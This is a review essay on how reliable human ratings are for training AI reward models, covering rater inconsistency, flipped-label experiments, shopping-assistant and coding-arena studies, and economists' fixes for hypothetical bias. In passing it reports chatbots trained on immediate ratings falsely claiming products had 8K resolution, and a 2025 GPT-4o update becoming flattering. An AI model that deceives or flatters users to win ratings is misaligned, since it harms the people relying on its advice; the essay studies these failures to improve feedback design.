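Inconsistent ratings are a more serious problem if they push the results in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters in half by consistency and found that the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Across raters, those who were more inconsistent tended to give lower average harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65.

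For this analysis, however, they did not measure consistency with repeated prompts. They took all the prompts a rater had scored on one theme, such as privacy, and calculated how much her scores varied:

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of her scores

A ratio well below 1 means that a rater scored prompts on the same theme alike, which the researchers treat as a sign of stable preferences. But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose a strict rater scores five prompts about fraud, from mildest to worst, at 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, while a lenient one gives them 10, 20, 40, 70 and 95. If random sets of their scores have variances of 625 and 900, the strict rater's ratio is about 0.03 and the lenient rater's about 1.4. The two broadly agree on which prompts are worse, and each might repeat their own scores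 exactly next week, yet the ratio makes the lenient rater look far less consistent.

A rater whose scores are mostly close to 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by her usual variance only partly corrects for this, because a few low scores on other themes can keep that variance high. Some of the link between consistency and harshness may therefore come from how the ratio is calculated.

Ghafouri and colleagues used the same measure for their most striking claim, that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. According to their appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen is 11.3% of 150, but the two numbers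 add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both comparisons.

Li and colleagues had also chosen mostly borderline prompts, on which a small shift in the average can easily reverse a verdict. Choosing harsher raters would reverse verdicts this way whether or not their judgments were more stable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters like this would produce a better reward model.

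### Inattention and ordinary noise

Raters may also give inconsistent scores because they aren't paying attention. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies remain among raters who passed attention checks and gave sensible scores to clear-cut prompts. They add that the inconsistencies depend on wording and content, which would not happen if raters were only careless.

Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed at least one of three attention checks. The remaining participants rated clearly harmful prompts 92 on average and clearly harmless ones 7, so few of them could have been clicking at random throughout. But a rater could pass all three checks and still skim later prompts. The typical participant took 65 minutes to rate 150 prompts and answer 60 questions about values and personality, which leaves less than half a minute per prompt.

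Another objection is that inconsistency is ordinary noise that averages out over many raters, or that a better statistical model could account for. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for some cases. If a rater picks response A in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for it, and developers can reasonably train on that. But they argue that two other cases need different remedies, though a single noise term would treat them alike. Developers should drop or discount a rater's answer if she has no opinion, and improve the question if her answer depends on the wording.

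This is a good reason to find out why answers vary, but it helps only when developers can tell the cases apart. Ghafouri and colleagues admit that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores. They reply that the noise will not average out because it is biased towards leniency, but this depends on their doubtful measure of consistency.

### Asking the same person again

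A few recent studies planned their repeated ratings in advance. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned after three days to judge 75 of the same pairs, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance.

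Converse found almost the same rate of agreement in interviews two years apart. If someone picks her usual favourite with probability p each time, her two choices will match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The expected agreement rate is 0.68 when p is 0.8, so about one choice in five would go against her usual preference. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because participants could also call the responses "about the same", and switching to that answer would not count as agreement.

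Raters may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they say which they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again in reverse order, they gave the same score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and for similarity of meaning in 19 of 24.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) provides better evidence against inattention as the explanation. It followed 404 people who judged some of the same scenarios in three or more sessions. They were less consistent on scenarios they found difficult, and slightly less consistent when they took longer to decide. Careless people usually rush, so these participants were probably torn between the options. A developer who removes inconsistent raters may lose some of the raters who think hardest. Statistical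 models of each person's choices also matched less well when more time had passed between sessions, which suggests some people had changed their minds.

People's general opinions about AI seem much more stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers showed 530 PRISM participants their own descriptions, written about 22 months earlier, of how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. But people easily agree with their own words, particularly if they wrote that a model should be factual and polite. Kirk and colleagues had also found only weak correlations between the qualities people called important in a survey and those they gave as reasons for choosing a response. Someone can want accuracy for years and still change their mind from day to day about which response is more accurate.

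Pooled ratings can be very stable even when individuals' ratings are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of preferences between ways of placing advertisements in AI responses, repeatedly split its data into random halves and estimated the preferences from each. The reliability was about 0.97, so random inconsistency had largely averaged out. But this cannot rule out an effect of wording, which would be the same in both halves.

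The format of a rating task also affects how closely raters agree. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared two ways of collecting judgments about aesthetic quality: scoring items one at a time and comparing them in pairs. With single scores, some raters gave the highest or lowest possible score 10% of the time and others 81%. Raters agreed more closely about the ranking when they compared pairs. PRISM and PluriHarms both use single scores, so their inconsistency rates may be higher than they would be with paired comparisons.

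Changes in wording or display can also shift comparisons, according to research by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cited in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026).

### Defending the rejected answer

Wu tested whether raters would notice if someone reversed their choice, as psychologists had done with photographs of faces. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After half the choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed only one response, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." For four pairs per person, the page showed the response that person had rejected.

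Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants pointed out none of their four swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, as their choice, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Some participants may have noticed more than they reported. Nine who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed it was a technical fault, or not wanted to complain to someone who was paying them. Wu replies that a company would record the same wrong label whether or not the rater noticed. That is true if the company's software has mixed up the answers, but in ordinary rating work nobody swaps them, and the company records the response the rater chose.

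The experiment shows that raters often have a weak memory of their choice, or little attachment to it. Like the experiment with faces, it does not show that the first choice was arbitrary. To test whether it was, Wu would have had to show participants the same pairs again, which the paper leaves for future research.

The participants' explanations suggest that some of the original preferences persisted. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the explanation fitted the response the participant had originally chosen, although a different one was on the screen. In 21% it fitted the one on the screen, and in most of the rest it was too vague to tell.

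### Reversed labels and the reward model

Wu also examined how a reward model is affected when some of the recorded choices are wrong. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains about 161,000 training comparisons. Wu reversed the choices in a random share of these and trained two kinds of reward model on them, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion. Wu then tested how well each model judged 8,552 other pairs, which kept their original labels.

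One measure was the reward margin, the average difference between the rewards for the preferred and the rejected response. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it for the larger one. The other measure was pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. For the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

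The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain the difference. Suppose raters prefer response A in 80% of comparisons, so that the best-fitting difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or 1.39. If someone reverses 20% of the labels at random, A wins

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

of the time, and the difference falls to the logarithm of 68/32, or 0.75. The margin has almost halved, but A still gets the higher reward, so accuracy has not changed.

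A smaller margin alone may do little harm, since developers can adjust for it as they would for a change of scale. But the rankings also changed. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked the two responses in the opposite order from the one trained on the original labels in 11% of test pairs. Accuracy hardly changed because almost as many rankings went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

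Reversals did the most damage when Wu concentrated them on close pairs, where the two rewards were almost equal. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs changed which response the smaller model scored higher in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for reversing the clearest 30%. Wu attributes this to reward models learning disproportionately from close pairs. This is worrying because people are probably least consistent when two responses are about equally good. But Wu reversed every pair in the closest 30%, whereas an undecided rater would get only about half of them the wrong way round. These choices would contain little information, but they would not consistently train the model on the opposite of what the rater wants.

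To test the effect on the responses users get, Wu tried best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several responses and a reward model picks the best. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The reward models trained on reversed labels selected responses, and the one trained on the original labels judged the results. With half the labels reversed, selection was no better than picking a response at random, as expected, because such labels contain no information about which response raters prefer. The faulty reward models still gave their selections higher scores as the number of responses grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think that selection was working. The model trained on half-reversed labels had also learned to favour longer responses.

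Wu mentions a similar failure outside the laboratory. A scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, affected which response counted as better in almost half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the release.

Wu's experiment measures the effect of errors added to HH-RLHF, so it does not show how much raters' existing inconsistency has already weakened the reward model. The dataset contained ordinary human inconsistency before Wu reversed any labels, and Wu's own participants agreed with its labels only 56% of the time. The finding that raters may go against their usual preference about one time in five therefore can't be compared directly with Wu's results, even though one in five lies between 16% and 33%.

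### What a repeated rating cannot reveal

Developers can repeat items to find raters who contradict themselves, but a consistent rater may still be measuring the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid rating. They give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative, when the developer also wanted emotional support.

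Consistency also doesn't protect against hypothetical bias. Suppose the rater in the painkiller example prefers the more reassuring answer on Monday and Thursday, and still prefers it when the developer rewords the question and reverses the order of the answers. She passes every test of a genuine preference in these studies. But if she had high blood pressure herself, she might choose the more accurate answer just as consistently.

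Imagined choices can even be more consistent than real ones, as in the Norwegian salmon experiment. Asking people about the photographs again would probably have produced much the same answers, with the same overstatement.

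## Judgments of AI output compared with what follows from using it

Asking a rater the same question twice shows how stable her answer is, but not whether the response she picked would have served the user better. To test that, researchers need to compare her choice with an outcome, such as whether the product met the buyer's needs or the program ran, or with the choice of someone who had to use the result. Several studies since 2025 have tried this, mostly in shopping and programming, where outcomes are fairly easy to observe.

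### Rating a shopping assistant before and after the purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise people in an imaginary shop. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution and have three to choose from. The chatbot can see their features and prices, but the shopper has to ask it about them. She then buys one or leaves.

Liang and colleagues distinguish between what the shopper expects when the conversation ends and what she should expect given the facts. Let z be her state of mind after the conversation, s the facts about the televisions, and U(s, z) how well things turn out if she acts on z when the facts are s. In simplified form, the two values are

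foresight value = sum over s of b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = sum over s of P(s) × U(s, z)

Here b(s | z) is the probability she gives to each possible set of facts after talking to the chatbot, and P(s) is a probability unaffected by the chatbot's answers. Her beliefs affect what she buys in both formulas, but in the first they also affect how good the purchase looks.

Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television. The right television is worth 1 to her, the wrong one −1, and leaving without one 0. One model has a 10% chance of being 8K. If the chatbot tells her this, she leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it assures her that the television is 8K, she might put the chance at 90% and buy it. The foresight value, which uses her estimate, is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the hindsight value, which uses the actual chance, is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The false claim therefore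 earns a better rating than the truth if she rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, but a worse one if she rates it after the purchase.

For training, Liang and colleagues had an AI model play the shoppers and compare pairs of conversations. The model judged them either as soon as they ended or after learning whether the product met the shopper's requirement. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the outcomes got worse. In one example, the resulting chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

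The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people recruited online, using 10 shopping scenarios. Participants decided whether to buy the product, then rated the service. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
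|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The outcome score was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

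The first ratings were almost useless for choosing between the chatbots. The 0.05 difference could easily be due to chance, and it favoured the chatbot that gave worse advice. Among people who used that chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the first rating and the outcome score.

However, nobody paid for a television or took one home, and the researchers had told participants what to look for. The study therefore shows the effect of knowing an outcome but not the effect of living with it. Paying might have made people ask more questions, but a real buyer who believed the chatbot would also have been satisfied until the television arrived.

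Shopping outcomes were also easy to simulate because the product list already contained the answer. For a question about painkillers, developers would need a model of what happens to patients. Liang and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate simulation gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead the user, as long as the chatbot's answers cannot influence the simulation. But if the simulation understates how often a drug raises blood pressure, raters who rely on it will still prefer the wrong advice.

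### Feeling helped and being helped

Users of a commercial chatbot have more at stake than these shoppers because they ask their own questions, but they often rate an answer before trying it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

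This shows that a personal stake does not guarantee a useful rating. A man who asks whether to quit his job to sell a product nobody wants has a lot to lose, but he may still click thumbs-up on an encouraging answer because he won't learn for months that it was wrong. However, OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode does not show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up ratings.

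Even people who have finished a task with an AI model's help can misjudge how useful it was. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI tools randomly allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current ones. The developers' mistaken estimate is still relevant to ratings. They had a real stake in the work and knew how each task had turned out, but they had to guess how long it would have taken without AI. A user who says an assistant saved her an hour is making the same kind of guess.

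### Voting with one's own code

Programmers' choices can also have consequences without an artificial purchase. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of the same name for a popular code editor. While a developer types, it shows her two suggestions from different AI models. She can insert either with a keystroke, which counts as a vote, or ignore both and keep typing. If she accepts bad code, she will have to fix it.

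Over three months, the extension collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users on 10 models. Chi and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter any prompt and vote on two models' answers. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding votes was 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With only 10 models, the true agreement could be much weaker or stronger.

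Chi and colleagues attribute the differences between the rankings to the tasks. Only 40% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts include any existing code, and only 2.6% ask for code to fill a gap, whereas most Copilot Arena suggestions fill one.

Their data support this explanation. When they compared votes on building websites and applications with votes on algorithm problems, 28 of 90 win rates between models differed by more than about 17 percentage points. Comparing Python with other programming languages produced only six differences that large. All these votes came from people working in their own editors, so changing the task can change the results even when the voters' stake stays much the same. The effect of the stake is unknown, because nobody voted on the same suggestions without having to use them.

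Users also favoured the first suggestion despite having a stake in the choice, picking it 86% of the time. If some votes went automatically to the first suggestion and the rest split evenly, 72% of votes would have been automatic. The extension randomised the order, so favouring the first suggestion did not help any particular model, but automatic votes contain no information about quality.

Chi and colleagues doubt that users were just pressing the easiest key, since those who chose the first suggestion took a median of six seconds. Perhaps many of them read it, found it good enough and stopped there. A developer may care a lot about getting working code but little about which of two working suggestions she gets. She would then rarely choose the second suggestion even when it was better, although her choice was real.

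Most suggestions received no vote. The extension served more than 4.5 million, nearly 400 for every vote, but many may have appeared when the developer already knew what to type. Chi and colleagues rank the models using only the votes. As with the salmon, a ranking based on accepted options is weak evidence of how often people want any of them.

### Running the program before judging it

A rater who only reads code has to imagine what it will do. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BIGCODEARENA*, built a voting website that runs both models' programs, so users can click through a web page or play a game before choosing. In one of their examples, two programs for a photo gallery both look reasonable as text, but one page is clearly better once they run.

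The website collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes for analysis, all from conversations in which someone had run the code. They had no votes from people who had only read the code, so they could not measure how much running a program changes a person's choice.

Zhuo and colleagues compared how well AI models judged programs with and without the results of running the code, such as screenshots or error messages. The judges predicted whether a human voter had preferred one program, preferred the other or called a tie. Thirteen of the 15 judges did better with the results. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. Two models from the same family did much worse with the results, which the researchers take as a sign that some judges handle images and text together poorly.

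Part of the improvement was to be expected, because the human voters had seen the programs run too, and a judge with the same information should agree with them more often whether or not their choices were good. Still, the improvement suggests that people's choices depended on things that were hard to see in the code. The gains were largest for diagrams and games, and smaller for algorithm problems.

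Zhuo and colleagues also asked two experienced programmers to run the code from 470 of the conversations and vote again. The programmers agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). This suggests that outside raters who can run a program may judge it much as its users do. However, some of the original voters were volunteers who had been asked to try varied prompts, and they may not have needed the programs either.

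Users who run a program often see only how it behaves in the first few moments. In 72% of the recorded sessions, they interacted with the result for 30 seconds or less. One user asked for an event planner, tested it by adding an event, and then complained that it looked boring and needed more emojis. A test that short can reveal dull colours, but it would miss a fault such as the planner losing its data after a week. Seeing only part of the outcome could therefore lead raters to give too much weight to whatever appears first.

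### Patches that maintainers had already accepted

Maintainers of open-source software decide whether to add proposed changes, called patches, to a project. Researchers asked four maintainers of three Python projects to make this decision hypothetically for 296 patches written by AI models, most of which had passed an automated test. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had actually accepted. They did not know which patches were written by AI, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

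All 47 patches had already been accepted, so any disagreement could only lower the figure. That may be why these experts seemed stricter when nothing depended on their decision, unlike shoppers, who say yes too readily in that situation.

Suppose a project receives 200 patches and accepts 100. If other maintainers later review all 200 hypothetically, they might accept 68 of the 100 the project accepted and 32 of the 100 it rejected. They would accept 100 in total, so they would be just as strict as the project. But a researcher who gave them only the accepted patches would find an acceptance rate of 68%. To learn whether hypothetical reviews are too strict, researchers would also need patches that the projects had rejected.

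The 68% is better evidence of disagreement between reviews. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many rejections may have been about finishing touches, on which reasonable reviewers differ.

The task also differed from real review in several ways:

- The maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks, and were told to ignore missing tests.
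- They judged old problems in old versions of the software, and standards may have changed.
- They could not ask the writer to fix a problem and then look again.
- They received hourly pay, plus a bonus if other reviewers thought their reviews were good, which may have encouraged them to find faults.

A real maintainer who accepts a patch may have to repair it later, while one who rejects it leaves users with the original problem. The judgments here had neither consequence, and it is hard to predict which would have mattered more.

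The researchers adjusted each model's score by dividing the share of its patches that maintainers accepted by the 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted, for instance, would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated test.

If the adjusted score is meant to estimate how many patches a real review would accept, the calculation works only if maintainers never accept a patch that a real review would reject. Suppose they accept 10% of such patches. If x is the share that a real review would accept, then

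0.68x + 0.10(1 − x) = 0.34

and x is about 41%, not 50%. The same random disagreement that makes reviewers reject good patches can make them accept bad ones, and the study measured only the first kind.

### Graders who know the work

People who do a job every day should know what good work looks like. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*) tested AI models on tasks that they and their colleagues regularly do at the research organisation Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They held the models to the standards they expect of people, and the two leading models scored 65% on average.

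In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a second round the following month with six models. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

These graders had a standard before they were asked the question, which ordinary raters often lack. Someone who has planned research projects knows that a sensible-looking plan can fail because the data don't exist. Hong found that models often relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings, problems that someone unfamiliar with the work might overlook.

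But grading a report is different from having to publish it. An editor with a deadline might accept a flawed draft and spend an hour repairing it, or she might be stricter because her name will be on it. Graders may also have mixed feelings about a test of whether AI can do their jobs. The gap between Epoch's results and the benchmark index could come from the tasks, the grading standard or both, so it does not measure hypothetical bias.

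### Separating the stake from everything else

The studies restore different things that an ordinary rater lacks:

| Who judged | Own need or familiar work | Knew how it turned out | Had to live with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers giving a second rating | No, the need was assigned | Yes, if they bought | No |
| ChatGPT users clicking thumbs-up | Usually their own need | Often not yet | Often |
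| Developers timed with and without AI | Their own projects | Yes, but not the time without AI | Yes |
| Copilot Arena users | Their own code | Not when voting | Yes |
| BigCodeArena users | Sometimes | Partly, by running the code | Sometimes |
| Maintainers reviewing patches | Familiar work | No | No |
| Epoch's graders | Familiar work | Only what they could see in the output | No |

None of these studies randomly assigns whether raters will have to use the output while keeping everything else the same. The shopping study comes closest to isolating one missing element, but that element is knowledge of the outcome rather than having to use the output.

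*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests how well AI judges predict developers' choices, but it also allows a rough comparison between people with and without a stake. Human annotators judged 30 examples of each of three kinds of coding help. Their majority choice matched the original user's in 83.3% of cases for code suggestions, 70.0% for chat answers and 66.7% for edits that a user had requested.

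At least for suggestions and edits, the original users were choosing code for their own files. If having a stake made people choose very differently, agreement on suggestions might be lower than this. However, Mittal and colleagues kept only cases where the developer accepted the second suggestion, to exclude people who took the first without looking. Such deliberate choices may be easier to predict. For edits, 20 matches out of 30 is too few to rule out guessing.

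The disagreements are also hard to interpret. The annotators had no stake, but they also hadn't written the surrounding code and may not have known what the developer planned to do next. Developers might also disagree with their own earlier choices, as raters do when they see the same pair again. Unless this inconsistency is measured, it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement is due to the annotators' lack of a stake.

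Mittal and colleagues scored each pair of responses on features such as clarity and error handling, then estimated how much weight users and AI judges gave to each feature. In chat, the AI judges gave more weight than users did to explanations of the code. With enough choices by human annotators, the same analysis could show whether people without a stake give the wrong weight to some features, which is the kind of distortion that comparisons cannot cancel out.

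An editor extension like Copilot Arena could also vary the stakes directly. A developer would choose between two suggestions for her own code, knowing beforehand whether the extension would insert her choice or leave her to write the code herself. These two conditions would be assigned at random, so the person, the project and the kind of task would be the same on average in both, and only the consequence would differ. The developer would have to choose every time, since otherwise she might ignore the pairs she couldn't use.

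One simple measure would be how often developers pick the first suggestion. If they did so 86% of the time when the choice was real and 90% when it was hypothetical, about 1,000 independent votes in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Copilot Arena collected more than five times that total in three months. Testing whether developers also weigh clarity or error handling differently in the two conditions would probably require more votes, but not a new kind of experiment.

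## Trials of methods for narrowing the gap

Economists have tried many ways of making imagined choices more like real ones. Some give respondents a stake in their answers. Others leave the choice imaginary and either try to get respondents to answer more carefully or honestly, or adjust the answers afterwards. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues found 56 studies that tested such methods in choice experiments.

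In about half of these studies, researchers could compare the answers with real choices or something close to them. The rest had only answers about imagined choices, one set given with the method and one without. In those studies, researchers assumed that people overstate what they would pay, so they counted a lower figure as a success. If the figure didn't change, they could not tell whether the method had failed or there had been no bias to remove.

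Suppose a shopper says she would pay $12 for a mug but would really pay $10, and a driver says he would pay $14 to avoid an hour's wait but would really pay $20. Taking 20% off every answer gives $9.60 for the mug, which is close to the real amount, and $11.20 for the wait, which is further from the real amount than his original answer. A real stake should move both answers closer to the real amounts.

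### Warnings, reminders and time to think

In 1999, the economists Cummings and Taylor proposed cheap talk, the best-known warning. Before asking any questions, the researcher tells people that survey answers tend to differ from real choices, suggests why, and asks them to answer as if the choice were real. Game theorists use the same term for communication that isn't binding.

Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, pooled 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowers stated values by about 20% on average. It works better for public goods, and when researchers also remind people of their budgets or of substitutes. It also works better where the actual gap is larger, which suggests that people do more than subtract a fixed share from every answer, and may explain why some trials found no effect. But a script warning that people usually name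 too high a figure gives those who name too low a figure no reason to raise it.

Individual trials have had mixed results. Haghani and colleagues describe one in which cheap talk helped only people who found the task easy, and another in which it reduced the bias but may also have made people's choices less consistent.

A narrower method is to remind people at every choice that they can refuse all the options. Ladenburg and Olsen (2014) found that this significantly changed total willingness to pay for a public good but had little effect on the trade-offs between its features. One would expect this if the reminder mainly corrects an inflated constant.

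Health economists have also given people more time to think. In one study, half the respondents had overnight to consider which vaccines they would buy, and were willing to pay less than those who answered at once. Later studies found reductions of up to about 40%.

Tilley and colleagues (2016) asked people in Africa how much they would need to be paid to take part in programmes to improve public hygiene. People with time to think named smaller sums than those who answered immediately. But actual take-up showed that both groups had named too little, so the extra time had made the answers less accurate. Without the take-up data, the smaller sums might have looked like an improvement.

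### Asking how sure people are

Researchers can also ask people who say yes how sure they are, and count the unsure ones as no. Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would give $20 to a wildlife charity, but only 35 of them are very sure. If 35 would really give, counting only the very sure answers corrects the total. Champ and colleagues (1997) found that hypothetical donations were well above real ones, but the difference was no longer significant when people were very certain of their answers.

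Blomquist, Blumenschein and Johannesson (2009), in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias using Follow-up Certainty Statements*, report that researchers have eliminated hypothetical bias with follow-up questions about how sure respondents are of their answers, using either a choice between "probably sure" and "definitely sure" or a 10-point scale. Penn and Hu (2023), in the meta-analysis *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found strong evidence that such questions can eliminate the gap or even overcorrect it.

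Researchers can overcorrect because they have to choose a certainty cut-off. If 35 people score their certainty at 8 or more and only 15 score it at 10, a researcher needs to know how many would really give before she can choose between a cut-off of 8 and one of 10. Counting unsure yeses as noes also cannot help when too few people have said yes.

Bobinac (2019) found in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in willingness to pay studies* that certainty reports can depend on irrelevant information. In a study of flood protection that Haghani and colleagues describe, allowing for uncertainty raised the estimated willingness to pay, which probably made the bias worse.

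### Promises and rewards for honesty

In *Preference Elicitation under Oath* (Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues, 2010), an early version of a paper published in 2013, participants could choose, before bidding in a Vickrey auction, whether to sign an oath to answer honestly. Their pay did not depend on signing.

In some of the auctions, participants bid to protect dolphins. When the money was imaginary, 47.7% of bids were higher than the bidder's earnings from the experiment, compared with 18.9% when bidders also took an oath. When the money was real, 26.7% of bids were zero, compared with 1.1% under oath. Jacquemet and colleagues argue that many people bid zero to get out of an auction they had not wanted to join, and that the real bids were therefore too low.

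But someone who doesn't want to pay for dolphins will also bid zero, and naming a small sum under oath has no consequences for her. The auctions in which the researchers assigned each participant a known value are better evidence, because they can detect bids that are too high as well as bids that are too low. In those auctions, people who had taken the oath bid closer to their assigned values than people who had real money at stake.

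The oath has had less effect in choice experiments. Haghani and colleagues found four such studies, and three showed no change in willingness to pay, although none of those three included real choices for comparison.

Another method, the Bayesian truth serum, pays people for honest answers without requiring researchers to know the right answer. People answer a question and predict how others will answer. They earn more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of raters prefer response A to response B, but raters on average expect only 20% to prefer it. Those who choose A earn a bonus despite being in the minority. A bonus for agreeing with another rater would have encouraged them to choose B.

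The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Menapace and Raffaelli (2020) compared its results with grocery purchases and found that it reduced hypothetical bias but did not eliminate it. A shopper may sincerely believe that she would buy salmon and still be wrong, so paying her to be honest won't always help.

### Carrying out one of the choices

Incentive alignment gives people a stake by making one of their choices real. *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis* (2005) tested this in a Chinese restaurant, where customers chose between dinner specials. Some made only imaginary choices, while others had one choice carried out. The second group's choices were better at predicting further choices that the researchers had left out of the analysis. A second experiment, with snacks, gave the same result.

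Drawing one choice at random and carrying it out is simple, but researchers must be able to supply every option they show. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) introduced a version that needs only one real product. Researchers estimate from a person's choices what she would pay for that product, then use the estimate as her bid in a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery. In a test with an iPod package, this version predicted purchases substantially better than the standard method.

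As theory predicts, people can treat a choice as real even when it has a very small chance of being carried out, so researchers can collect hundreds of such choices and carry out only one. In *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021) had participants make 378 decisions about buying snacks and carried out one of them. Raising the chance that a decision would be carried out to one in five made no significant difference to how often people bought.

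### Using imagined answers as predictors

Researchers who have data on some real choices can estimate one model from both real and imagined choices. The imagined choices supply most of the information about trade-offs, while the real ones correct the constant and the scale. Haghani and colleagues report that such models often outperform those based only on imagined choices. But if people weigh the features differently when the choice is real, a model that uses the same weights for both will be wrong.

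Researchers can also base the imaginary options on something the respondent has actually done. Chiu and Guevara (2019) took commuters' actual trips and asked what they would choose if the way they had travelled became worse or the alternatives became better. A conventional survey understated the value of time, but this method gave values that were statistically indistinguishable from those in real choices.

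Bernheim and colleagues need imagined answers only to vary with real choices in a stable way, not to be accurate. Their experiment covered 189 snacks, each at 25 and 75 cents. When the choices were real, participants bought the average snack 28% of the time at the lower price and 20% at the higher one, a drop of about 7.5 percentage points. In imaginary choices the drop was 15.9 points. Adding a cheap talk script, which warns participants about hypothetical bias, made this estimate worse, raising it to 18.8 points.

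To test their own method, the researchers pretended to know real sales of each snack at only one of the two prices. They fitted a line relating real purchases to imagined ones:

real share = a + b × imagined share

They then used the line to predict real purchases at both prices, and estimated a drop of 7.9 percentage points. The imagined drop was 15.9 points, so the line's slope, b, must have been about 0.5. Each extra percentage point of imagined purchases therefore predicted about half a point of real ones.

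The method works even though the bias differed between the two prices. Judging from the reported averages, people overstated their purchases by about 11 percentage points at 25 cents and 3 points at 75 cents. Subtracting the same amount from both purchase rates would have left the drop between the two prices at 15.9 points.

The method can fail if the real data cover too narrow a range. When the researchers used real sales data from only the lower price, some versions of the method estimated a drop of more than 14 points, almost twice the true figure. They recommend the method mainly where a survey can describe the choice fully and respondents resemble the people who will make that choice. In a second test, on an online lending platform, the method's estimates were again close to the results of a real experiment.

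### Designs for rating tasks

Several of these methods have counterparts for people who judge AI outputs:

| Design | Where researchers have tried something like it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The rater chooses which system will do a task of her own | Copilot Arena, where developers chose code for their own files | Finding raters with suitable tasks |
| A "no preference" button | BigCodeArena, where voters could call a tie | Fewer usable comparisons |
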